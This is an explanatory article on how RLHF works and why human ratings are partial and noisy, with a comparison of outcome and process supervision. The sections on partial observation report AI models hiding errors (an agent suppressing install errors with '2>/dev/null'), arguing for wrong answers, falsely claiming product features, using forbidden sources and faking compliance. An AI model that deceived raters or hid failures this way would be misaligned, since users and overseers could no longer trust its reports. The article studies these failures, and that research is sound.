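# Why human feedback in RLHF is partial and delayed, and what process supervision changes

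## How human ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write a rule for what they want but people can recognise it, as with a helpful answer or a good summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the modern form of the method to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which people compared clips of Atari games and the system learned from their choices. OpenAI applied the method in 2022 to InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and then to ChatGPT.

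People usually give these judgements once, on a finished answer. They may not have seen everything that went into it, and they cannot yet know what effects it will have. In process supervision, people instead judge each step towards the answer. Comparing the two methods requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

### An answer as a trajectory

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a sequence of states and actions. A state is the situation at some moment, an action is what the system does next, and a policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The full sequence, (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is a trajectory, and its number of steps is the horizon, H. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) attaches a reward to every step and adds these up to get the value of the trajectory. The value of a policy is the average value of the trajectories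 it produces.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself. The analyst can define a piece as a token (a word or part of one), a line of reasoning, or the whole answer. Standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, treats the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, so H = 1. This is convenient, but it hides the steps within the answer.

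Take a small problem. A shop buys 200 notebooks at €2 each, sells 60 per cent of them at €5 and the rest at half that price, then gives a tenth of its profit to charity. How much does it keep? A model answers in ten steps:

1. The notebooks cost 200 × 2 = 400.
2. The shop sells 60 per cent of 200, which is 120, at full price.
3. Those bring in 120 × 5 = 600.
4. That leaves 200 − 120 = 90 notebooks.
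5. Half price is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.50.
6. The rest bring in 90 × 2.50 = 225.
7. Revenue is 600 + 225 = 825.
8. Profit is 825 − 400 = 425.
9. The donation is 42.50.
10. The shop keeps 382.50.

Step four is wrong. There are 80 notebooks left, not 90, and the shop keeps €360. The error carries through steps six to ten, though the arithmetic in each is correct. If each line counts as one action, H = 10.

### From comparisons to a trained model

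A base language model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on example answers to make it respond to questions. For InstructGPT, they used roughly 10,000 examples, according to Lambert. Later training starts from this fine-tuned model.

Next they sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists other forms of feedback, including demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques. Comparisons are the most common form, largely because they are easy to give. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. It gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma", and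 another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The rater prefers the longer reply. The dataset entry records the choice but not the reason for it, so the rater could have preferred that reply for the correct name, the caveat or both.

Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The link between these numbers and people's choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in reward:

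P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that A will win 50 per cent of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, that rises to about 73 per cent, so B is still expected to win more than a quarter of the time. A gap of 2 raises A's chance to about 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not absolute levels.

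To build the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single score, r, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts.

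From here on the reward model stands in for the raters. The language model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref the model before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and β sets the price of drifting. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is imperfect, and without a restraint the policy may exploit its weaknesses instead of getting better.

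In the exact solution to this objective, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. This is why *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that optimisation can magnify errors in the reward that looked minor when developers fitted it. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

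### What each kind of feedback reveals

Outcome supervision gives feedback once, on the finished trajectory or its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. Jia and colleagues define the two as data formats. In the first, a trajectory has one total reward at the end, and in the second, it has a reward after every action. They treat comparisons between whole answers as an extension of outcome supervision, so ordinary RLHF counts as outcome supervision.

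| Feedback | What the rater enters | What a learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| End score | 0, wrong answer | There is at least one error somewhere in ten steps |
| Comparison with a solution that reaches €360 | The other one is better | The order of the two, but not whether either is right |
| Step labels | Correct, except for step four | The place of the error |

The labels in the last row depend on whether the instructions to raters count step six as correct, since it multiplies correctly but starts from a wrong number. Lambert notes that step labels usually concern the step itself and don't necessarily show whether the solution is still on the right path. By that convention, only step four is incorrect.

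In a slightly different version of the example, the model writes the same false step four, but at step six it multiplies 80 by 2.50, as if it had never written 90, and arrives at €360. The end score is now perfect. If raters look mainly at the result, they may be as likely to prefer this solution as one without mistakes. Only the step labels still record a mistake. Jia and colleagues identify this case, a wrong step followed by a right answer, as one that process supervision can correct.

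An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score whole trajectories, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to score individual steps. Lambert uses "ORM" more narrowly, for a model that predicts whether the final answer is correct. To train that kind of ORM, developers label every token of a solution according to whether its final answer is correct, so the false step four in the lucky version of the notebook solution would be labeled "correct". To train a PRM, they label only the end of each step, typically with −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and +1 for correct. A model that scores steps is a PRM even if developers computed its training labels from final outcomes.

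Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a good or bad result. Step labels do much of this work in advance, but a learner given only end scores has to infer the answer statistically from many attempts. Solutions that contain "200 − 120 = 90" fail more often than solutions that contain "200 − 120 = 80", and the difference eventually points to step four. The number of rated attempts, or trajectories, needed to find a policy within a chosen error of the best one is called the sample complexity.

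Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. Suppose the best policy solves 90 problems in 100, and a learner solves 60 of its first 100 and 80 of its next 100. Its regret so far is 30 + 10 = 40 problems. Sample complexity counts only the ratings, not these failures. A method that experiments recklessly but learns fast can therefore do well on sample complexity and poorly on regret.

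### Four defects of a human rating

So far the rater has been reliable. Real ratings have at least four defects, which are easy to run together:

- Under partial observation, the rater sees only part of what the model did or caused. Someone who sees only the line "the shop keeps €360" from the lucky solution will approve it, however careful they are.
- Ratings are noisy when people with the same material in front of them reach different verdicts, whether by chance or because they want different things. Two people read all ten steps, and one likes the detail while the other would have preferred three lines.
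- A rating can depend on the rater's internal state, a hidden variable such as mood, attention or confidence. The person who catches step four at nine in the morning lets it pass in the sixtieth solution of the afternoon.
- The timing can be wrong, because a rating comes too late to guide the steps it judges or too early to reflect their consequences. A score after step ten arrives six steps after the slip, and still before the shop's owner has spent money that is not there.

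These problems need different remedies. Adding raters averages out chance errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make because they see only the last line. Fatigue produces errors that cluster in time, so treating them as independent misjudges how reliable a batch of ratings is. Even an alert, consistent and fully informed rater at step ten cannot report what will happen next month.

### Human ratings in current training

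Human judgement is now one source of reward among several. Where a program can check the answer, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as typical of mathematics and coding. JetBrains used only verifiable rewards in the reinforcement learning stage of Mellum 2. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so the developers could avoid a learned reward model and its noise.

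For tasks without such a check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision. A rubric is a list of criteria, which another language model usually applies. Language models can also supply preferences. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs about a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If he is right, using models instead of people replaces scattered errors with systematic ones, which are harder to notice.

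Developers combine these sources in different proportions. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA applied RLHF and RLVR in one stage and sent each sample to the matching checker or reward model. For the larger model, Super, it also trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and then transferred the teacher's abilities to the final model. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model is a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores and ranks them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the original method by dropping the conventional reward model. The model under training judges answers against rubrics instead, and the developers report needing only a minimal set of human annotations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives rubric scores nine times the weight of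 rule-based checks, which are included to limit how much the model can exploit the rubric scores.

People still supply preference data, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of the model's post-training dataset.

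Changing the source of a reward does not by itself change when it arrives. In the competitive-programming tasks of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a program receives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, however long the reasoning behind it. Super gets finer feedback in its later distillation stage, where a teacher model, rather than a person, scores every token the student writes.

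## What raters cannot see

A rating can reflect only what the rater saw, however finely it divides the answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but some raters thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

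Users of chatbots are often in a similar position. When ChatGPT searches the web, users see the answer but not the pages behind it, and OpenAI may use their thumbs up or down in training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this second example and works out mathematically what RLHF learns from a rater with a partial view.

### How good the behaviour looks

Their model attaches rewards to states, so a trajectory τ here is just a sequence of states. G(τ) is the trajectory's true return, and J(π) is the value of policy π. Developers want to maximise J.

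The rater sees observations instead of states. An observation kernel, P_O(o | s), gives the probability that state s produces observation o. If each state always produces the same observation, the kernel is deterministic, and a function O(τ) gives the sequence of observations from trajectory τ. Even with a deterministic kernel, many different trajectories may produce the same sequence, so the rater cannot always tell which one occurred.

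Having seen o, the rater forms a belief B(τ | o), a probability for each trajectory that might lie behind it. The belief need not be accurate or even sensible. The rater then values what they saw at its expected return under that belief,

V(o) = sum over all τ of B(τ | o) · G(τ)

and chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry model, with V in place of the reward.

Ordinary RLHF, which Lang and colleagues call naive in this setting, ignores the difference between o and τ. It treats each choice as a comparison of two trajectories that the rater saw in full. Since the Bradley–Terry model never gives the same probability for two different gaps, enough comparisons pin down V(O(τ)) − V(O(τ′)) for every pair of trajectories, and the algorithm takes this for the difference in their true returns. Up to a constant, what it learns is therefore

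G_obs(τ) = V(O(τ))

and the later reinforcement learning maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the policy's trajectories. J_obs measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater. Collecting more comparisons does not bring it closer to J, because the argument already assumes an unlimited number of them.

J_obs and J coincide without full observation in one case, which does not occur with real raters. If a rater knew exactly which policy was at work and reasoned perfectly about its effects, they could work out its average return without watching anything.

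### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater with a partial view can err in two directions. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a trajectory as E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ)) and the underestimation error as E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). They then compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

- π exhibits **deceptive inflation** if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The rater overestimates it more, and it looks better.
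- π exhibits **overjustification** if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The rater underestimates it less, but it really is worse.

Overjustification is the less familiar of the two, since giving people accurate information is normally good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor going through last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can count as deceptive simply because training favoured behaviour that leaves raters with false beliefs.

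Their central theorem compares π_obs with π\*, the policy with the highest true return J. Suppose that observations are deterministic, that π\* does not maximise J_obs, and that π_obs maximises J_obs but not J. Then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals the overestimates minus the underestimates: J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. Moving from π\* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must rise. This means that either Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

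*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) states the same result as an inequality. When the policy changes from π\* to π_obs, the rater's error must shift in the policy's favour by at least as much as the true return falls.

The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, but it concerns the exact maximum of J_obs. Developers usually stop training well short of that maximum, and the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the policy even further from it. Under these assumptions, the theorem establishes the direction of the pressure but not how far a real model moves in that direction.

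### A worked example

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent works in a user's terminal. It has earned 1 point by installing the drivers for a graphics card, and can now stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The attempt succeeds with probability p. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also append "2>/dev/null" to the command, which discards any error messages. The user dislikes this, so a failure hidden this way loses 6 points.

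The rater reads only the log. If only the drivers appear in it, the agent may have stopped there, for a true return of 1, or failed and hidden the failure, for a true return of 1 − 6 = −5. Let p_H be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure.

If p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the rater values the ambiguous log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Half the time, an agent that hides errors produces a log of successful installation, which the rater correctly values at 11. Otherwise it produces the ambiguous log. Its J_obs is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

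| After installing the drivers, the agent | J (p = 0.5) | J_obs (p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5) | J (p = 0.1) | J_obs (p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF favours hiding them. This is deceptive inflation, because hiding the errors makes the agent's behaviour look better to raters and raises their average overestimate of it from 0 to 1.5.

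One objection is that raters may be suspicious of an empty log, especially if a silent failure has misled them before. In the first setting, suspicion does work. Once p_H exceeds 5/6, logging errors has the highest J_obs, and the rater gets the behaviour they want.

In the second setting, CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But the rater is very suspicious (p_H = 0.9) and thinks a log that ends with the drivers is probably a cover-up, which makes stopping look terrible. RLHF therefore favours a visible attempt that will probably fail. This overjustification lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5 and the average underestimate from 5.4 to 0.

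A more trusting rater would not fix the second setting either. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while hiding errors produces it only when the installation fails and otherwise produces a visible success. Hiding errors therefore scores higher than stopping on J_obs by p × (10 + 6p_H), which is positive whatever the rater believes, as long as success is possible. In that case naive RLHF never chooses stopping, even when p is below one third and stopping is truly best.

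### Recovering the true return

If developers knew what the rater believed on seeing each log, they could credit the rater's approval to what the rater thought the agent did, rather than to what it actually did. In the robot-hand case, positive feedback would then count in favour of grasping the ball, even though the hand was only in front of it.

Lang and colleagues ask how much an unlimited supply of comparisons would then reveal. With full observation, the comparisons fix the return of every trajectory up to an additive constant, which is all that matters for choosing a policy. With partial observation and known beliefs, a return function G̃ is consistent with all the rater's choices exactly when

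G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to a set they call the ambiguity. A function G′ belongs to it if it passes two tests. Some assignment of rewards to states must generate it, and its average under the rater's beliefs must be zero for every possible observation. In their notation the set is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns returns into the rater's expected returns and **Γ** turns state rewards into returns.

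The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose a rater who sees that log thinks both cases are equally likely. Adding 100 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it would leave the average, and therefore the rater's choices, unchanged. A learner could settle on those rewards, which strongly favor suppressing errors, and further ratings of logs would never correct the mistake.

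In a second example, the rater's feedback is enough to work out the value of each outcome, but naive RLHF still fails. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, though the agent can add a flag that prints a long report, which the user would rather not read. Under naive RLHF, the agent learns to skip NumPy and take credit for installing it if the rater is trusting, or to print the unwanted report if the rater is sceptical. The only ambiguous log is the one that ends with Python, because the agent may have stopped there or installed NumPy silently. The value of stopping there can be worked out from the rater's feedback on the unambiguous logs, which contain the same states in other combinations. The value of a silent installation can then be worked out from the rater's opinion of the ambiguous log.

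Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater, in four settings. Naive RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the CUDA case with p and p_H at 0.5, that version still learned to hide the errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory also left an ambiguity in that setting.

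### When nobody knows the rater's beliefs

This requires a probability for every trajectory given every observation. Those probabilities differ from person to person, and nobody could write them down for a real task. Lang and colleagues concede that people do not form such beliefs about a complex environment. Their model also leaves out hidden variables inside the rater, such as moods and changing beliefs.

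They first reply that the belief model need not be exact. If there is no ambiguity, and the assumed beliefs differ from the real ones by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times a factor that depends on the beliefs and the size of the returns. But this factor can become very large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

Lang and Forré drop beliefs about whole trajectories and suppose instead that people think in features, such as "the hand is holding the ball" or "the proof is correct". A trajectory has each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of those degrees, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. A rater who sees only an observation uses their beliefs about these degrees instead of the real values. This version also covers raters who see everything but cannot judge it, such as someone who has every line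 of an attempted proof and still doesn't know whether it is correct.

In this model, the ambiguity vanishes if the belief model is complete. It is complete, in particular, when combinations of the rater's beliefs about the available observations can reproduce every mix of features that the environment allows. But if, for example, a rater never sees anything that makes them suspect suppressed errors, their feedback gives no information about how much they would mind such errors.

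The features are still unknown. To get around this, Lang and Forré introduce *covering*. A belief model covers the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. A covering model that is also complete can replace the true model and leads to the same returns. One way to obtain coverage is to find features that a linear map converts into the rater's own, consistent with what the rater believes about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such features, since researchers have found linear maps from those representations to concepts that people can interpret.

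This removes the need for an exact belief model, but someone must still establish that the substitute covers what raters believe, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for doing so. It may often be easier to improve the raters' view than to model its defects. Lang and colleagues mention two ways to improve it: paying for full inspection of some trajectories, or letting the rater question the AI system about what it did. The second depends on getting honest answers, which remains an unsolved problem.

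### Approval and correctness in experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether RLHF raises approval more than correctness. They trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters (small by current standards), on tasks with known right answers. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote Python programs.

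For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

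Then 35 experienced readers and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes to judge each argument, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
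|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points for the first row. After RLHF, raters still used the full three minutes on arguments and spent slightly longer on programs than before, but the outputs had become harder to judge. Arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited invented statistics that sounded plausible. Faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they passed the tests raters wrote, whereas the earlier model's faulty programs usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved, and the model's mistakes misled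 people far less often.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" became a standard citation for the claim that normal RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and dispute that the training was normal. In the reading task, the training program cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. Under these conditions, a model could hardly learn to answer correctly but could still learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, the program truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

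Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result.

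Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of it on the forum LessWrong. They say truncation is common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

On that defence, the reading experiment is close to a direct test of Lang and colleagues' model. An evaluator that cannot see the passage rewards arguments that sound right, and the trained model's skill at making them also works on people who have the passage and three minutes to use it. This is a real finding about partial observation, but a poor guide to how much RLHF misleads people when developers give their models the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues re-examined only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody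 knows how raters would have judged the corrected model. They accept, however, that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that could read a table of product features that the customer could not see. During training, a larger language model played the customer and rated the conversation before finding out what the product was really like. They scored utility as −1 for a purchase that missed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. As training went on, satisfaction rose while average utility fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

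They also ran a study with 200 people, using a chatbot trained in the same way. Participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, but its average utility was −0.16. When buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65. A second chatbot, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, received a similar initial rating, 3.69, but had an average utility of 0.43. Nobody could have told from the initial ratings which chatbot helped its customers and which harmed them. The study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, and the training ratings came from a language model, so it does not show how much real customers' ratings would have changed the chatbot's behavior.

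The pattern also appears without human raters. When Li and colleagues rewarded small models only for correct answers to search questions, the models went from using a forbidden source of answers in under 1 per cent of runs to using it in nearly all of them.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies models that fake compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that look dangerous but would not work. Across six public checkpoints from two model families, those trained on preferences did not fake compliance more often than those trained only on example answers (p = 0.44). A sample this small could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that preference training increases every kind of dishonesty.

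### What step feedback would reveal

Step feedback usually collects more ratings and also shows the rater more of what happened. Only showing the rater more helps with partial observation. Rating every line of the CUDA log would not help the rater find the hidden error, because the log does not contain it.

Showing the rater each command would completely solve the problem in that example. A rater who sees the instruction to discard errors, and then no success message, can infer that the installation failed. The rater can also see when the agent simply stopped. No two trajectories look alike any more, so J_obs equals J for a rater who reads the commands correctly, and that rater can also tell the two kinds of success apart. A list of the search models' actions would show their use of a forbidden source just as clearly.

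In other cases, raters can see the steps but lack the facts needed to judge them. Any customer can read the single step "This television has 8K resolution", but they can't tell that it is false without the table of features. An invented statistic in an argument about a long passage is easier to catch because the rater has the passage, but checking every sentence takes more than three minutes. Wen and colleagues asked only for a verdict on the whole output, and they leave open whether finer feedback would have protected their raters. It might well help where a single step is easier to check than the whole, as in much of mathematics.

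Some effects of a response never appear in its text. A list of commands does not show whether an installation broke another program on the same machine, so someone has to inspect the machine to find out. The text also cannot show consequences that occur after the rating. If the steps a rater reads are a model's written reasoning, that reasoning may not show the process that produced the answer.

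## Noise and disagreement in comparisons

A comparison between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, even if the rater sees everything and judges it well, because there are only two possible verdicts. It carries a full bit only when both verdicts are equally likely. If one output is clearly better, nearly every rater picks it, so the comparison gives the learner almost no information.

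### What one comparison carries

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better of two outputs wins a comparison with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap between them. The Fisher information, which measures how much one comparison helps to estimate Δ, is p(1 − p). After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

| Reward gap Δ | p | Bits per comparison | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
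|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.84 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.058 | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |

The last column is 100 divided by p(1 − p), and 1/(p(1 − p)) equals e^Δ + 2 + e^(−Δ). When the reward gap is large, each extra point therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. At a gap of 10, the same precision takes 2.2 million comparisons. A bound on sample complexity has to hold for the least informative pair the learner might face, so if rewards span a range R, the bound usually contains a factor of about e^R.

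Measuring a large gap takes many comparisons because only upsets, where the worse output wins, show how large the gap is. An upset happens about once in 149 comparisons if the gap is 5, and about once in 404 if it is 6. To tell these gaps apart, the learner needs enough comparisons to estimate how often upsets happen.

Outputs of intermediate quality can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. A learner that can find them may measure a gap of 10 as four gaps of 2.5, which takes about 23,000 comparisons in total. The exponential factor applies when a learner has no such outputs or doesn't choose its comparisons well.

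To weigh risks, a learner needs to know how much better one output is than another, not just which is better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins otherwise. The gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 10 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters comparing a win with the safe option would pick the safe option about once in 8,100 comparisons if a win is worth 9 points, and once in 59,900 if it is worth 11. A few thousand comparisons are too few to tell these two values apart. Raters who never made a mistake would be even less help, because they would pick the win every time in both cases. In this model, raters must be somewhat inconsistent for their choices to show how strongly they prefer one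 outcome to another.

Comparisons also never reveal a constant added to every reward. This is harmless for whole answers to a prompt, since each answer gets the constant once. But it can change which behavior is best when the constant applies to every step and trajectories differ in length. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

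### Error, bias and disagreement

Suppose ten people compare two answers and split six to four. The split may be random error, where all ten are unsure and a second round would produce a different six. It may come from a systematic bias, such as favouring whichever answer appears first, which would recur in every round. Or it may reflect real disagreement, where six people want a short answer, four want a detailed one, and all ten would choose the same way next week.

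Standard RLHF treats all of this variation as random error. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), it assumes a fixed underlying preference with noise around it, which also means assuming that raters' states don't change. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random from systematic variation because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn.

Asking the same person again reveals random error, and swapping the order of the answers or rewording the question reveals some biases. If people each answer consistently but still differ from one another, they may disagree about what is good, or they may have understood the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The remedy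 in that case is a clearer question, whereas a real difference in values might call for a model that adapts to each user.

### How often raters agree

Few studies have the same person judge a comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

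The sample is small, but it gives a rough baseline. If a person picks the response they usually prefer 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they will make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of repeated comparisons. Two people with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree 68 per cent of the time, so modest agreement between people does not show that they want different things.

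Agreement between people varies widely with the task. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, although they spent over an hour on each comparison. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 pairs of chatbot answers approached 80 per cent. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0 per cent of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.118.

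In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why raters disagree. Using individual raters' verdicts, they found opposed preferences in 39 per cent of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none. They then read samples of these pairs. Length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one pair, the two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in an answer played a part in 14 and 24 per cent of cases, respectively. Over 75 per cent of disagreements involved taste or an unclear request. The researchers inferred these causes from the answers, without asking raters to choose again, so some of the disagreements may still be random error.

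Developers often discard information about rater disagreement before training. A majority vote gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous five. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, combined across raters. The model scored the winning answer 1.57 points higher on average where raters agreed, and still 1.34 points higher where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

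Ghafouri and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that some ratings reflect no preference. In PRISM, which also records scores out of 100, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

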